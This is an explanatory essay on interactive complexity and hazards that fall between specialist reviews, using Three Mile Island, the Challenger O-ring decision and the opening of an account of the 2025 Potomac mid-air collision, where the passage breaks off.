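# Interactive complexity and hazards that fall between specialist reviewers

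## Perrow's theory of interactive complexity and the accident at Three Mile Island

Interactive complexity is a property of technical systems whose parts can affect one another in sequences that are unfamiliar, unplanned or not visible to the people running them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that such systems will eventually have serious accidents if they also lack slack, and that extra warnings and safeguards can add to the danger. Engineers and sociologists have disputed the argument ever since. It matters in practice because organisations mostly check large systems in parts, and some dangers arise only when the parts are combined.

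A specialist review is a safety check limited to one part, one discipline or one type of risk. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, has structural engineers examine the wing, software engineers the flight computer and human-factors specialists the cockpit displays. A reactor builder has separate groups for the core, the pipework and the training of operators. There are good reasons to divide the work this way. A reviewer who has spent twenty years on valves finds faults that a generalist would miss. Nobody could read all the drawings, procedures and test reports of a nuclear plant, so they have to be shared out. Managers and regulators also want to know who is responsible for what, which is clearer when one person signs off on each subsystem than when forty people sign off on the whole design.

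The alternative is an integration review, a safety check of the assembled system, including its operators and surroundings. It is harder to do and to assign. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) observe that engineers typically work at the level of components and their specifications, and that checking each component against its specification does not generally capture how the whole system will behave in use. Such checks can miss an interaction hazard, a danger that arises from a combination of parts that are each acceptable when judged alone. These hazards tend to occur at an interface, where two parts, or the work of two teams, affect each other. Engineers look for them, and for simpler dangers, through hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, carried out before it does. Perrow doubted that any such search could be complete, based on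 his close reading of what went wrong in the control room at Three Mile Island. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy have since extended his doubt to AI systems in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*

### The accident of 28 March 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurised water reactor built by Babcock and Wilcox. Two separate circuits of water carried its heat away. In the primary circuit, water passed through the core under enough pressure to stay liquid, then gave up its heat in the steam generators. That heat boiled the feedwater of the secondary circuit, and the steam drove the turbine. The pressurizer, a tank on the primary circuit, kept the pressure steady with a cushion of steam above its water. A relief valve on the pressurizer could open to release excess pressure.

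The accident began in the secondary circuit, where a faulty check valve had let water into the equipment that cleans the feedwater. Perrow considered this leak the probable trigger in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). The main feedwater pumps stopped and the turbine shut down. Backup pumps started, but their water could not reach the steam generators because workers had closed two valves for a routine test and had not reopened them. The steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty minutes in other manufacturers' designs.

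Because the heat had nowhere to go, pressure in the primary circuit rose. The relief valve opened, as designed, and the reactor shut itself down. The core still needed water, because radioactive decay produces heat even after the chain reaction stops. The relief valve should have closed once the pressure dropped, but it stuck open and coolant escaped through it. An indicator in the control room showed the valve as closed because it registered only that the control system had sent the command to close.

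As coolant drained away and the pressure fell further, the emergency high-pressure injection system came on automatically and pumped water in. The low pressure in the reactor suggested to the operators that there was too little water, but the high and still rising level in the pressurizer suggested too much. Water was turning to steam in the core and pushing the remaining liquid up into the pressurizer, but the plant had no instrument that directly measured the water level in the core. The operators relied on the pressurizer reading and cut the emergency injection back to about half.

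Water no longer covered the core. In 1981, Perrow still wrote of a damaged core that might have melted. In his later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he wrote that over half the core had melted. He credited someone who arrived fresh in the control room about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest.

### Why each step made sense at the time

The President's Commission that investigated the accident blamed many parties, but mainly the operators, who in its view should have known that the reactor was losing coolant. Perrow reviewed the same testimony and found that the operators had mostly followed their training and instruments.

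The closed backup valves were the most blatant error, and Perrow thought they were also the one that better training would do least to prevent. The plant had one or two thousand valves. Testing and maintenance regularly put some of them in unusual positions, and staff testified that at any given time they would expect to find one or two in the wrong position for no good reason.

The misleading indicator was added after the relief valve had failed once before in the same unit. Until that failure, operators had no easy way to tell whether the valve was open. The new indicator was a cheap remedy that showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. Escaping coolant should also have shown up in readings from the drain pipe behind the valve, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so those readings were no longer reliable. Operators also read a temperature of 230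 degrees off another control room display, while the computer's printout, running about an hour late, gave 285. The higher figure would have led them to act differently. Perrow suspects that they misread the display because 285 did not fit what they thought was happening.

The decision to cut back emergency cooling turned a mishap into a partial meltdown. Operators feared letting the pressurizer "go solid", or fill up completely. Without its steam cushion, the pressurizer can no longer absorb changes in pressure, and parts of the system can be seriously damaged. Operators could easily prevent that by overriding the injection pumps by hand. Some experts at Babcock and Wilcox shared the fear, as did at least one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. Operators had trained for accidents with one main cause and a prepared remedy. Their instructors did not simulate accidents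 with several causes because the possible combinations are nearly limitless. A member of the President's Commission remarked that the operators had to decide about the injection before they could know which decision was wrong, and a Babcock and Wilcox engineer who was testifying agreed.

So many alarms were sounding that the crew turned some of them off. When the pressure spiked briefly, an operator blamed a faulty instrument, which was a fair guess because several instruments were faulty that day. The Essex Corporation, a consultancy hired by the regulator, concluded that the human errors came from the design of the equipment, the presentation of information, the emergency procedures and the training. Perrow was blunter in his book, writing that "the system caused the accident, not the operators." The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes this line as typical of him.

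### Complexity, coupling and the system accident

Two months after the accident, Babcock and Wilcox said at a press conference that one valve had failed, that the plant had the means to cope, and that the operators had not followed procedure. Perrow called this the "discrete accident" view and noted that owners like it because it leaves only one thing to fix. He counted four failures, as he later wrote in *Accidents, Normal*. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators would have handled any one of them easily. Separate reviewers of the relief valve, the backup feedwater and the indicator could each have concluded, correctly, that the plant would survive the failure of the part they reviewed.

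Perrow's general theory sorts systems along two dimensions. The first is how their parts interact. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a stoppage predictably delays the later steps. In a complex system, such as a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, a fault in one stage can cause a puzzling reading in the other. Perrow lists the features that make interactions complex: parts crowded close together, one component serving several others, feedback loops, controls that affect each other, and operators who must infer the state of the process from indirect signs.

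The other dimension is coupling. Tightly coupled parts have little slack between them, so a disturbance in one spreads before anyone can step in. Processes cannot wait, the order of steps is fixed, and the only buffers are those the designers thought to include. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a note on the book for health care workers, describes tight coupling as meaning that a process, once started, must finish within a certain period. The two or three minutes before the steam generators boiled dry are an example.

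The two dimensions give four combinations. Most manufacturing is linear and loosely coupled. A dam is linear and tightly coupled, so when it fails, people understand what is happening but cannot stop it. A university is complex and loosely coupled. It is full of unexpected interactions, but a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants are complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expects them to have what he calls system accidents or normal accidents, in which several failures interact in a way the designers did not anticipate. By "normal" he means that the possibility is built into the system, not that such accidents happen often. Most accidents in the other three categories, and in nuclear plants too, are component failure accidents, which he says are preventable. In these, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in an anticipated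 sequence.

Perrow objects to adding a safeguard in response to a dangerous combination because the safeguard is one more part, with its own ways of failing and its own connections to everything around it. The indicator at Three Mile Island was a safeguard. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), who disagree with Perrow on much else, describe another case in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. In 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Safeguards may also encourage people to run a system harder than they otherwise would.

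Perrow also found a dilemma about who should be in charge. In a tightly coupled system there is no time for discussion, so the response to trouble has to be set in advance by people at the top, who can see the whole system. In a complex system those people have not foreseen the trouble, and only those close to the equipment can work out what a set of small, odd failures means, so they need freedom to depart from the plan. *Accidents, Normal* concludes that an organisation can hardly be centralised and decentralised at once. Three Mile Island illustrates both sides of the dilemma. The automatic injection was the correct centralised response, but the operators mistakenly overrode it on local judgement. After the accident the industry issued new instructions that favoured keeping the injection on. Within months, as Perrow reports, staff at another plant followed them and found them dangerous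 there, and the experts moved back towards the old rule.

Perrow thought only massive redesign would solve the problem. If a system could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas, he thought society should abandon it, scale it back, or rebuild it with simpler interactions and more slack.

### Objections and replies

Researchers who studied what they called high-reliability organisations were more hopeful than Perrow. They looked at aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and electricity grids, where disasters seemed likely but rarely happened. They attributed the good records to constant training, learning from near misses, backup people and equipment, and a shared commitment to safety. They also reported that authority in these organisations moved between the centre and the front line as the situation required. If that is right, people in some control rooms have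 already solved Perrow's dilemma.

Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control and the aircraft carriers studied were not both complex and tightly coupled. They say air traffic control is safe because its designers divided it into sectors with narrow, carefully managed handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct mistakes. Perrow similarly says that separation rules loosen the coupling of air traffic. Carriers in peacetime, when the researchers went aboard, can delay flights or send aircraft elsewhere. Bourrier (2011) adds that the original researchers decided at the outset which organisations counted as highly reliable, and that neither their concept nor Perrow's covers many cases. Perrow held that system accidents will occur in complex and tightly coupled systems whether or not staff follow high-reliability practices, so good safety records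 in loosely coupled systems cannot refute his claim.

A fairer test of the two theories needs a system that is complex, tightly coupled and run by people who care a great deal about safety. The political scientist Scott Sagan chose the American nuclear arsenal. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he tested both theories against its accidents and near misses and, according to Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, found high-reliability theory inadequate. The record includes a false alert in 1979, when American forces began preparing to retaliate against a nonexistent Soviet attack. *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, traces the alert to training data entering the warning computers at the same moment as a brief circuit failure at a ground station. Sagan's result supports Perrow but is not decisive, because none of these near misses ended in a nuclear explosion, and a defender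 of the high-reliability school can call that reliability. Sagan also changed Perrow's theory by giving much more weight to the limits of what people can take in and to the interests of rival groups within the military, which made training ineffective and hindered learning.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins thinks such additions, though presented as extensions of the theory, replace it. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he also complains that the theory applies to very few accidents and that its concepts are too ill-defined to show which ones. Perrow grants that system accidents are rare. He excludes even Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which he attributes to large and avoidable mistakes. The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. In his 1981 article Perrow wrote of parts that are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as if these were one property.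 He later treated them as two separate dimensions, but Dulac and colleagues hold that the one leads to the other. This gives limited help to a reviewer who wants to know in advance whether a system has the dangerous combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. In his defence Perrow cites Wolf and Berniker (1999), who worked out measures of complexity and coupling for the petroleum industry and whose results, he says, support the theory. So measurement seems possible, at least within a single industry whose plants resemble one another.

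Nancy Leveson, an engineer who works on the safety of software-heavy systems, accepts Perrow's two dimensions but rejects his fatalism. She, Dulac and Marais argue that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy (duplicate parts and backup devices). They agree that redundancy adds complexity, but consider it one of the least effective and most expensive remedies. They prefer to remove the hazard by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, cutting unnecessary connections, or fitting plugs that go only into the correct socket. They add that designers don't have to foresee every sequence of events. A ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has listed all the ways it might sink. Leveson later built on these ideas to develop a method of hazard analysis for whole systems.

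Perrow is closer to this view than his critics allow. He too recommends simpler and more loosely coupled designs. *Accidents, Normal* says that almost all systems that began as both complex and tightly coupled have since become simpler or more loosely coupled. The jet engine, he notes, is simpler than the piston engine it replaced. He even allows that nuclear plants may become highly reliable in time. He was later somewhat reassured when many computers failed over the date change at the start of 2000 but the failures stayed isolated from one another. The two sides still differ largely in their guesses about whether owners will pay for slack. Dulac and colleagues admit that designers choose complex and tightly coupled systems because these do more and run more efficiently, and that how much efficiency to give up for safety is a moral and political question as well as a technical one.

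### What people knew beforehand

The most important objection for specialist review is to calling such accidents "unforeseeable". Kroll and colleagues call it a common misconception that disasters such as Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Challenger were freak products of complexity. They write that, on closer examination, people knew of the hazards in advance and did not act on them, for organisational, political and economic reasons. *Machine Failing* gives a clear example from the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for long periods without a restart. This danger arose between the people who wrote the software and the people who used it. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low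 priority because they did not expect soldiers to leave the computer on for so long.

There were also warnings of this kind before the accident at Three Mile Island. Most of what follows comes from Perrow's article. On 24 September 1977, the relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, which also had a Babcock and Wilcox reactor. The level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure in the core fell, and the operators cut back the emergency injection. The plant was running at about nine per cent of capacity, and the crew found the open valve before the core was damaged.

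Babcock and Wilcox sent an engineer, Kelly, to investigate. He wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with this equipment against cutting the injection back too soon. His superior, Dunn, pressed the matter. The memo went to the customer services division, which dealt with anything that might interrupt a plant's operation, such as a pressurizer going solid, whereas Kelly and Dunn were worried about the core melting. Meanwhile the training department assured them that operators already had instructions not to cut back, although the crew at Davis-Besse had just done so. After months without an answer, an engineer named Walters ran into Karrasch, who was handling the memo in customer services, at the water cooler. Karrasch said something to the effect that it was okay, no problem. Walters wondered whether Karrasch meant that going solid was no problem or that uncovering the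 core was no problem, but he let it drop.

A second warning came from outside the company. Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility considering buying a similar reactor, described nearly the whole accident sequence in a long memo. It covered the loss of coolant, the misleading rise in the pressurizer's water level, the fear of letting the pressurizer fill completely ("going solid"), the reduced injection of coolant, and the damage to the core. The regulator had the memo by November 1977, acknowledged the problem and told nobody else. Babcock and Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later, two months before the accident, that it had considered all these matters.

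The President's Commission called this a failure of communication, but Perrow thought the phrase explained nothing. Karrasch insisted that he had simply given the memo a low priority, behind work required by new safety rules. Perrow sided with him, arguing that the priority was wrong only in retrospect. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and nobody had a workable system for analysing them. If every laboratory, vendor and plant received every warning, they would have too many to handle. Honest disagreement also caused some of the delay, since experts within the company believed that following Kelly's advice would make the pressurizer go solid. Perrow concluded that messages like these are recognized as warnings only when investigators go back to look for them.

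That is a good defence of the operators, whom nobody had warned, and a fair description of working life at a busy company, but it is much weaker support for the claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident. Kelly's memo deserved more attention than an anonymous item among 2,000 reports, because it described a real event at another Babcock and Wilcox reactor, where the corresponding valve had stuck open and trained operators had made the same choice. In *Accidents, Normal* Perrow says the designers had not conceived that steam in the system could produce misleading readings. That may be true, but Michelson had described misleading readings well over a year before the accident. The people in the control room could not understand the accident while it was happening, but the industry could have foreseen it. Perrow tends to treat incomprehensible and unforeseeable as the same thing, and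 his theory explains the operators' confusion much better than the industry's failure to anticipate the accident.

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, goes further and disputes the theory's best example. He argues that management failures, particularly in passing on information, readily explain the accident, and that this explanation shifts blame away from front-line staff just as well as Perrow's does. Perrow partly concedes the point. In his purest system accident nobody does anything seriously wrong, yet he writes that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Even so, a management failure and an interaction hazard can occur together. In this case the managers failed to pass on knowledge of an interaction, partly because each office read the memo as a question about its own subject.

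Hindsight makes it risky to judge whether a review was sound, so the judgement has to rest on the information the reviewers had at the time. Perrow describes a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that federal inspectors declared very safe shortly before a toxic release. When they returned afterwards, they found "an accident waiting to happen". He also points out that investigators who blame an accident on two conditions seldom look for plants that had both conditions and no accident.

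An accident caused by a hazard that fell between specialists can be classified by what people knew beforehand. If nobody examined the dangerous combination, the remedy is a wider or better analysis. If someone understood it but the knowledge did not reach anyone who could act, more analysis would only produce another warning that does not reach them. If the people in charge heard the warning and went ahead, the problem is one of authority and incentives, which neither better analysis nor better communication will fix. Three Mile Island belongs mainly in the second group, although the combination was entirely new to the operators. Different offices can fall into different groups within the same accident, so each has to be considered separately.

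## The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets and burned into the large fuel tank beside it. Several factors combined to cause the accident, but reviewers could see the danger beforehand. Engineers at NASA had been objecting to the joint for more than eight years, and the night before the launch, engineers at the company that built it argued against going ahead.

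### How the joint sealed and why it failed

The contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the boosters in Utah and sent them by rail in segments, which crews stacked at the Kennedy Space Center. Where two segments met, a tongue on the upper rim slid into a groove on the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around this "field joint" to keep the gas in, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning fuel. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (June 1986), pressure at ignition was supposed to push on the putty, which would compress the air in front of it, and the air would force the first (primary) ring into the gap. The secondary ring behind it was a backup.

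In 1977 Thiokol engineers pressurized a motor case with water and found that the joint opened, although the company had expected the pressure to clamp it tighter. The steel walls bulged outward on either side of the stiffer joint and bent the tongue and groove apart. In the joint that failed on Challenger, the gap at the primary O-ring could widen by about 0.029 inches within 0.6 seconds of ignition. The O-rings had to seal before the gap opened far, or spring back fast enough to keep filling it.

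Rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold. In bench tests in 1985, Thiokol squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart about as fast as the joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

The fit of the segments also mattered. Earlier flights had slightly enlarged the two segments that met at the failed joint, leaving an average gap of 0.004 inches before ignition. That was tight enough to squash the ring against all three walls of its groove, so gas could not get behind it and push it into place. After the accident, investigators tried different gaps and temperatures in a small test rig. With a starting gap of 0.020 inches, the rings usually sealed even at 25°F. With a gap of 0.004 inches, they failed at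 25°F and consistently sealed without letting gas past only once the temperature reached 55°F. In these tests, the seal usually worked in the cold or with a tight fit, but not with both together.

The putty could make matters worse by holding the gas back for half a second or more, by which time the gap was almost fully open. It could also hide a leaking ring when workers checked a newly assembled joint by pumping gas between the two rings. Engineers therefore raised the test pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and at launch these holes directed jets of hot gas at the primary ring. In the nozzle joints, which had similar seals, the share of flights with ring damage rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent as the test pressure increased. The leak check fits Perrow's warning that safeguards bring new hazards well, although the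 holes also had the benefit of letting gas reach the ring without delay.

On the morning of the launch the air was 36°F, and the Commission estimated that the coldest part of the failed joint was 28°F. Smoke puffed from the joint less than a second after ignition, and a flame appeared at 58 seconds. Debris may have plugged the leak until the shuttle's movements shook the debris loose. Rainwater may also have frozen in the joint and lifted the secondary ring. All these factors affected a single joint that one contractor had designed and one NASA project office supervised, so reviewers did not have to look across specialties to find the danger.

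### Four years of acceptable damage

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the boosters. After the 1977 test, one of its engineers, Leon Ray, reported that leaving the joint unchanged was unacceptable. He later wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed, warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, Thiokol's engineers took the test as a sign of strength because the case leaked only in the last few of 20 pressure cycles. Later full-scale firings did not leak, and Marshall's managers deferred to Thiokol, which knew more about solid-fuel rockets than they did.

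In 1980 a committee that NASA had appointed to check the shuttle's readiness asked for test firings at temperatures from 40 to 90°F and a pressure test with one of the two rings removed. Programme officials answered that existing and planned tests were enough, and the committee accepted this.

Every shuttle launch required flight readiness reviews at four levels. Contractors certified their own hardware in writing at Level IV. NASA's project managers reviewed it at Level III, where Marshall held several boards of its own. The shuttle programme manager in Houston ran Level II. The associate administrator for space flight chaired the Level I review about two weeks before launch. Presentations were shorter at higher levels because more projects had to share the time. The Rogers Commission compared the O-ring damage with what each board heard, and the table gives the main cases.

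| Flight | O-ring damage | What the next Level I review heard |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring in a field joint | Nothing |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Erosion of up to 0.090 inches was possible but acceptable |
| 51-C, January 1985, rings at 53°F | Soot passed primary rings in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring | The risk was acceptable; no mention of temperature |
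| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; gas eroded the secondary ring too | The problem was closed, because of a stronger leak check |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Erosion in a nozzle joint; soot passed primary rings in two field joints | Nozzle erosion was within past experience; nothing about the field joints |
| 61-C, January 1986, rings at 58°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | No anomalies, three days after the launch |

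The argument for accepting erosion dates from early 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut out of it had sealed in the laboratory at three times the motor's pressure, which left a margin of about five per cent. On flight 51-B, a ring in the nozzle joint then lost nearly twice the calculated maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, that if the analysis had been wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joint as well. Mulloy answered that the ring on 51-B had never been able to seal, that a weak leak check had failed to catch it, and that the field joints already had the stronger check. He was assuming that any ring that passed the leak check would seal at launch.

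Managers also kept relying on the secondary O-ring after NASA had officially stopped counting it as a backup. In December 1982 Marshall changed the joint's rating from "Criticality 1R", meaning it had a backup, to "Criticality 1", meaning a single failure could destroy the shuttle. Tests had shown that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters granted a waiver. Most managers still believed the secondary ring would work in all but rare cases. In February 1985 participants in the Level I review were still told that the risk was acceptable partly because of "redundancy".

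Detail was lost as the briefings after flight 51-C moved up the levels of review. On 12 February 1985, Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office saw 18 pages on the O-rings, including a warning that cold made gas more likely to get past them. Nine days later, the Level I review saw a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. Nobody has been shown to have falsified anything. Each level passed a conclusion upward without the evidence needed to challenge it, so the four levels of review were not four independent checks.

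Other routes for the information failed. After the 51-B damage, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for six flights in a row. The Level I and II managers did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The booster project did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so it sent no anomaly reports on it to Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager. Five days before Challenger's launch, staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed in the tracking system.

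On 19 August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave officials at NASA headquarters a full history of the O-ring damage. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint the most critical problem, but recommended that flights continue while they worked on it. The Commission judged the briefing detailed enough that the joint should have been repaired before the next launch. Less than three weeks before the briefing, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his vice president in writing that a failure of the field joint would cost lives. Thiokol set up a task force, but by October Boisjoly and his colleague Robert Ebeling were complaining that it could not get the help it needed.

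### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Ebeling heard that the temperature in Florida would fall to around 20°F overnight and called the engineers together. At about 8:45 that evening they began a telephone conference with NASA managers at Marshall and Kennedy. The Rogers Commission reconstructed the call from testimony. Boisjoly described the black soot behind the rings on flight 51-C, the coldest launch so far, and presented the bench tests on cold rubber. He feared that by the time a cold primary ring sealed, the joint would have opened too far for the secondary ring to help. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, their temperature on 51-C.

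The 53°F figure was the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight, and nobody had shown that the seal would fail just below it. Someone on the line pointed out that flight 61-A had also had soot behind its rings, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that there had been much less of it, but he could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. Mulloy cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. He objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, when 24 flights had succeeded without one. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's booster manager, said he could not recommend launching and asked for five minutes to confer privately.

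The break lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with photographs and a sketch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then decided to recommend the launch. They reasoned that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, and that the secondary ring would be in place if the primary failed. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night its engineers tried instead to prove that the motor would fail, and could not.

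At Kennedy, Thiokol's representative Allan McDonald kept arguing during the break. He understood why NASA disputed 53°F, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he believed the motor was qualified. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was about 55°F. McDonald called this reading "asinine", because that much fuel would hardly cool even after hours of extreme cold, while the rings near the surface would get cold. When the conference resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at NASA, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

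Reinartz decided not to tell Level II about the dispute, although his deputy had urged him to alert Aldrich. Late that night, he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich, but only about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. Aldrich, Level I head Jesse Moore, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center did not learn of Thiokol's objections before the launch. The Rogers Commission found that no safety or reliability specialist took part in the conference because nobody had thought to invite one.

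### The flights without damage

That night the managers compared only the seven flights on which field joints had been damaged. The O-ring temperatures on those flights were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which show no obvious pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included, because all of them took place at 66°F or above. The Rogers Commission found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. (The boosters from one of the 20 sank, so their joints could not be inspected.) If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would have been about 1 in 250.

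This comparison leaves out the nozzle joints, which were often damaged in warm weather. Leak-check pressure, rather than cold, could explain the damage on the four cold flights, since all of them came after engineers had raised it to 200 pounds per square inch in the field joints. But the pattern remains among the 15 flights with the higher pressure, with damage on all four cold flights and two of the 11 warm ones.

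Statisticians later estimated the risk from the same flights. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with some condition. They treated the six field joints on each flight as separate trials. If p is the probability of heat damage to a joint's primary ring and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their formula is:

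ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

This gives each joint about a 14 per cent chance of damage at 60°F and an 82 per cent chance at 31°F, the launch temperature they used. At 82 per cent, about five joints out of six would be damaged. They then estimated the chance that damage would destroy the whole seal, since most damaged rings still held. They put the probability of catastrophic failure at about 2 per cent at 60°F and at least 13 per cent at 31°F.

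These figures are uncertain, because 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight and the formula may not hold that far down. Still, the calculation needed only data that NASA and Thiokol already had, and neither had done it. By this estimate, the joint would have been unsafe even on a warmer day, since a 2 per cent risk means losing one shuttle in every 50 launches.

### Pressure, habit or poor judgement

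The Rogers Commission called the decision to launch flawed and thought that the people responsible would probably have decided otherwise if they had known all the facts. It criticised Marshall for trying to solve serious problems internally, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to please a major customer. In *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the House Committee on Science and Technology agreed that Marshall should have reported the temperature dispute, but held that the underlying fault was years of poor technical decisions by people who had the information. It also blamed the pressure to reach 24 flights a year, which it admitted Congress had helped to create.

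*Power to Explore* is less critical of Marshall. It argues that the managers had studied the joint, sincerely believed it was safe and told their superiors so, and therefore could not have prevented an accident they did not expect. Their sincerity is plausible, but it doesn't excuse keeping that belief after flight 51-B had contradicted the calculation behind it.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain how sincere people could go on believing this. She described a "normalization of deviance", in which a group repeatedly accepts a departure from what it expected until the departure seems normal. The designers had expected no erosion at all. Each time it appeared, engineers analysed it and found a reason to fly, and the next successful flight became a precedent. On her account, the managers mostly followed the rules, and the pressure to launch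 influenced them more through shared assumptions than through any conscious gamble with lives. She used the term "structural secrecy" for how standard paperwork, specialised language and divisions between offices keep people from understanding one another's work, even when nobody is hiding anything.

The Commission's account implies that better reporting would have prevented the accident, while Vaughan's implies that it might have helped little, because the reports would have honestly described the risk as acceptable. The August 1985 briefing supports Vaughan, since headquarters heard the history and the flights continued. So does Boisjoly's testimony that some of the test data had made him comfortable with flying in normal conditions. The final night fits the Commission's account better, because by then most of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, and both the launch director and Marshall's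 director testified that they would have objected if they had known. Their testimony may reflect hindsight, since they gave it after seven people had died, but it is hard to imagine them simply ignoring the engineers.

Perrow thought Vaughan's emphasis on culture obscured the use of power. In his 1999 afterword to *Normal Accidents*, he argued that managers had overruled engineers who knew better, which fits his refusal to count Challenger as a system accident. The private half hour at Thiokol supports his argument but explains less about the years in which engineers and managers had agreed to keep flying.

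### Were the separate reviews sound?

Ray's review of the joint, the 1980 committee's questions and the 1982 change of rating were all sound, but the reviews that allowed the shuttle to keep flying were not. They relied on a doubtful backup seal, kept a safety margin that a flight had already exceeded, and never compared flights that had O-ring damage with flights that did not. Nobody had worked out how cold, a tight fit and slow putty would act together, and the Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed. Even without a complete theory, Boisjoly and his colleagues could see that cold was dangerous. The people in charge at Marshall and Thiokol heard their warning and overrode it, and it never reached Aldrich and Moore the night before the launch.

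A short briefing to top managers could have worked if it had included the strongest evidence against flying and the names of those who disagreed. Sending them every detail would not have been a good remedy. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that NASA's internal communications already contained too much information, with too little indication of what mattered.

The closest the Challenger case came to a hazard falling between specialists was on the morning of the launch. A team inspecting the pad for ice also measured the surface temperature of the boosters. It was about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the lower end of the right booster, whose joint failed later that day. The team did not report the readings because NASA had no launch rule for the boosters' surface temperature.

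## The 2025 mid-air collision at Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents, found nothing wrong with the engines, structure or flight controls of either aircraft, and the pilots and controllers were all qualified. The danger came from the combination of a helicopter route, a runway approach, a type of altimeter and several air traffic practices. Different offices of the Army and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both runs American air traffic control and certifies aircraft, were responsible for these elements. Controllers at the airport had been asking since 2013 for the helicopter route to be moved.

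### The last five minutes

The jet, PSA Airlines flight 5342, was arriving from Wichita, Kansas, with 64 people aboard. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its pilots were heading for runway 1, the longest at the airport, when the tower controller asked if they could take runway 33 instead, and they agreed. Their new path curved to the east and back across the river, over Helicopter Route 4. The helicopter was flying south along that route. Its crew of three was on an annual evaluation flight with night vision goggles.

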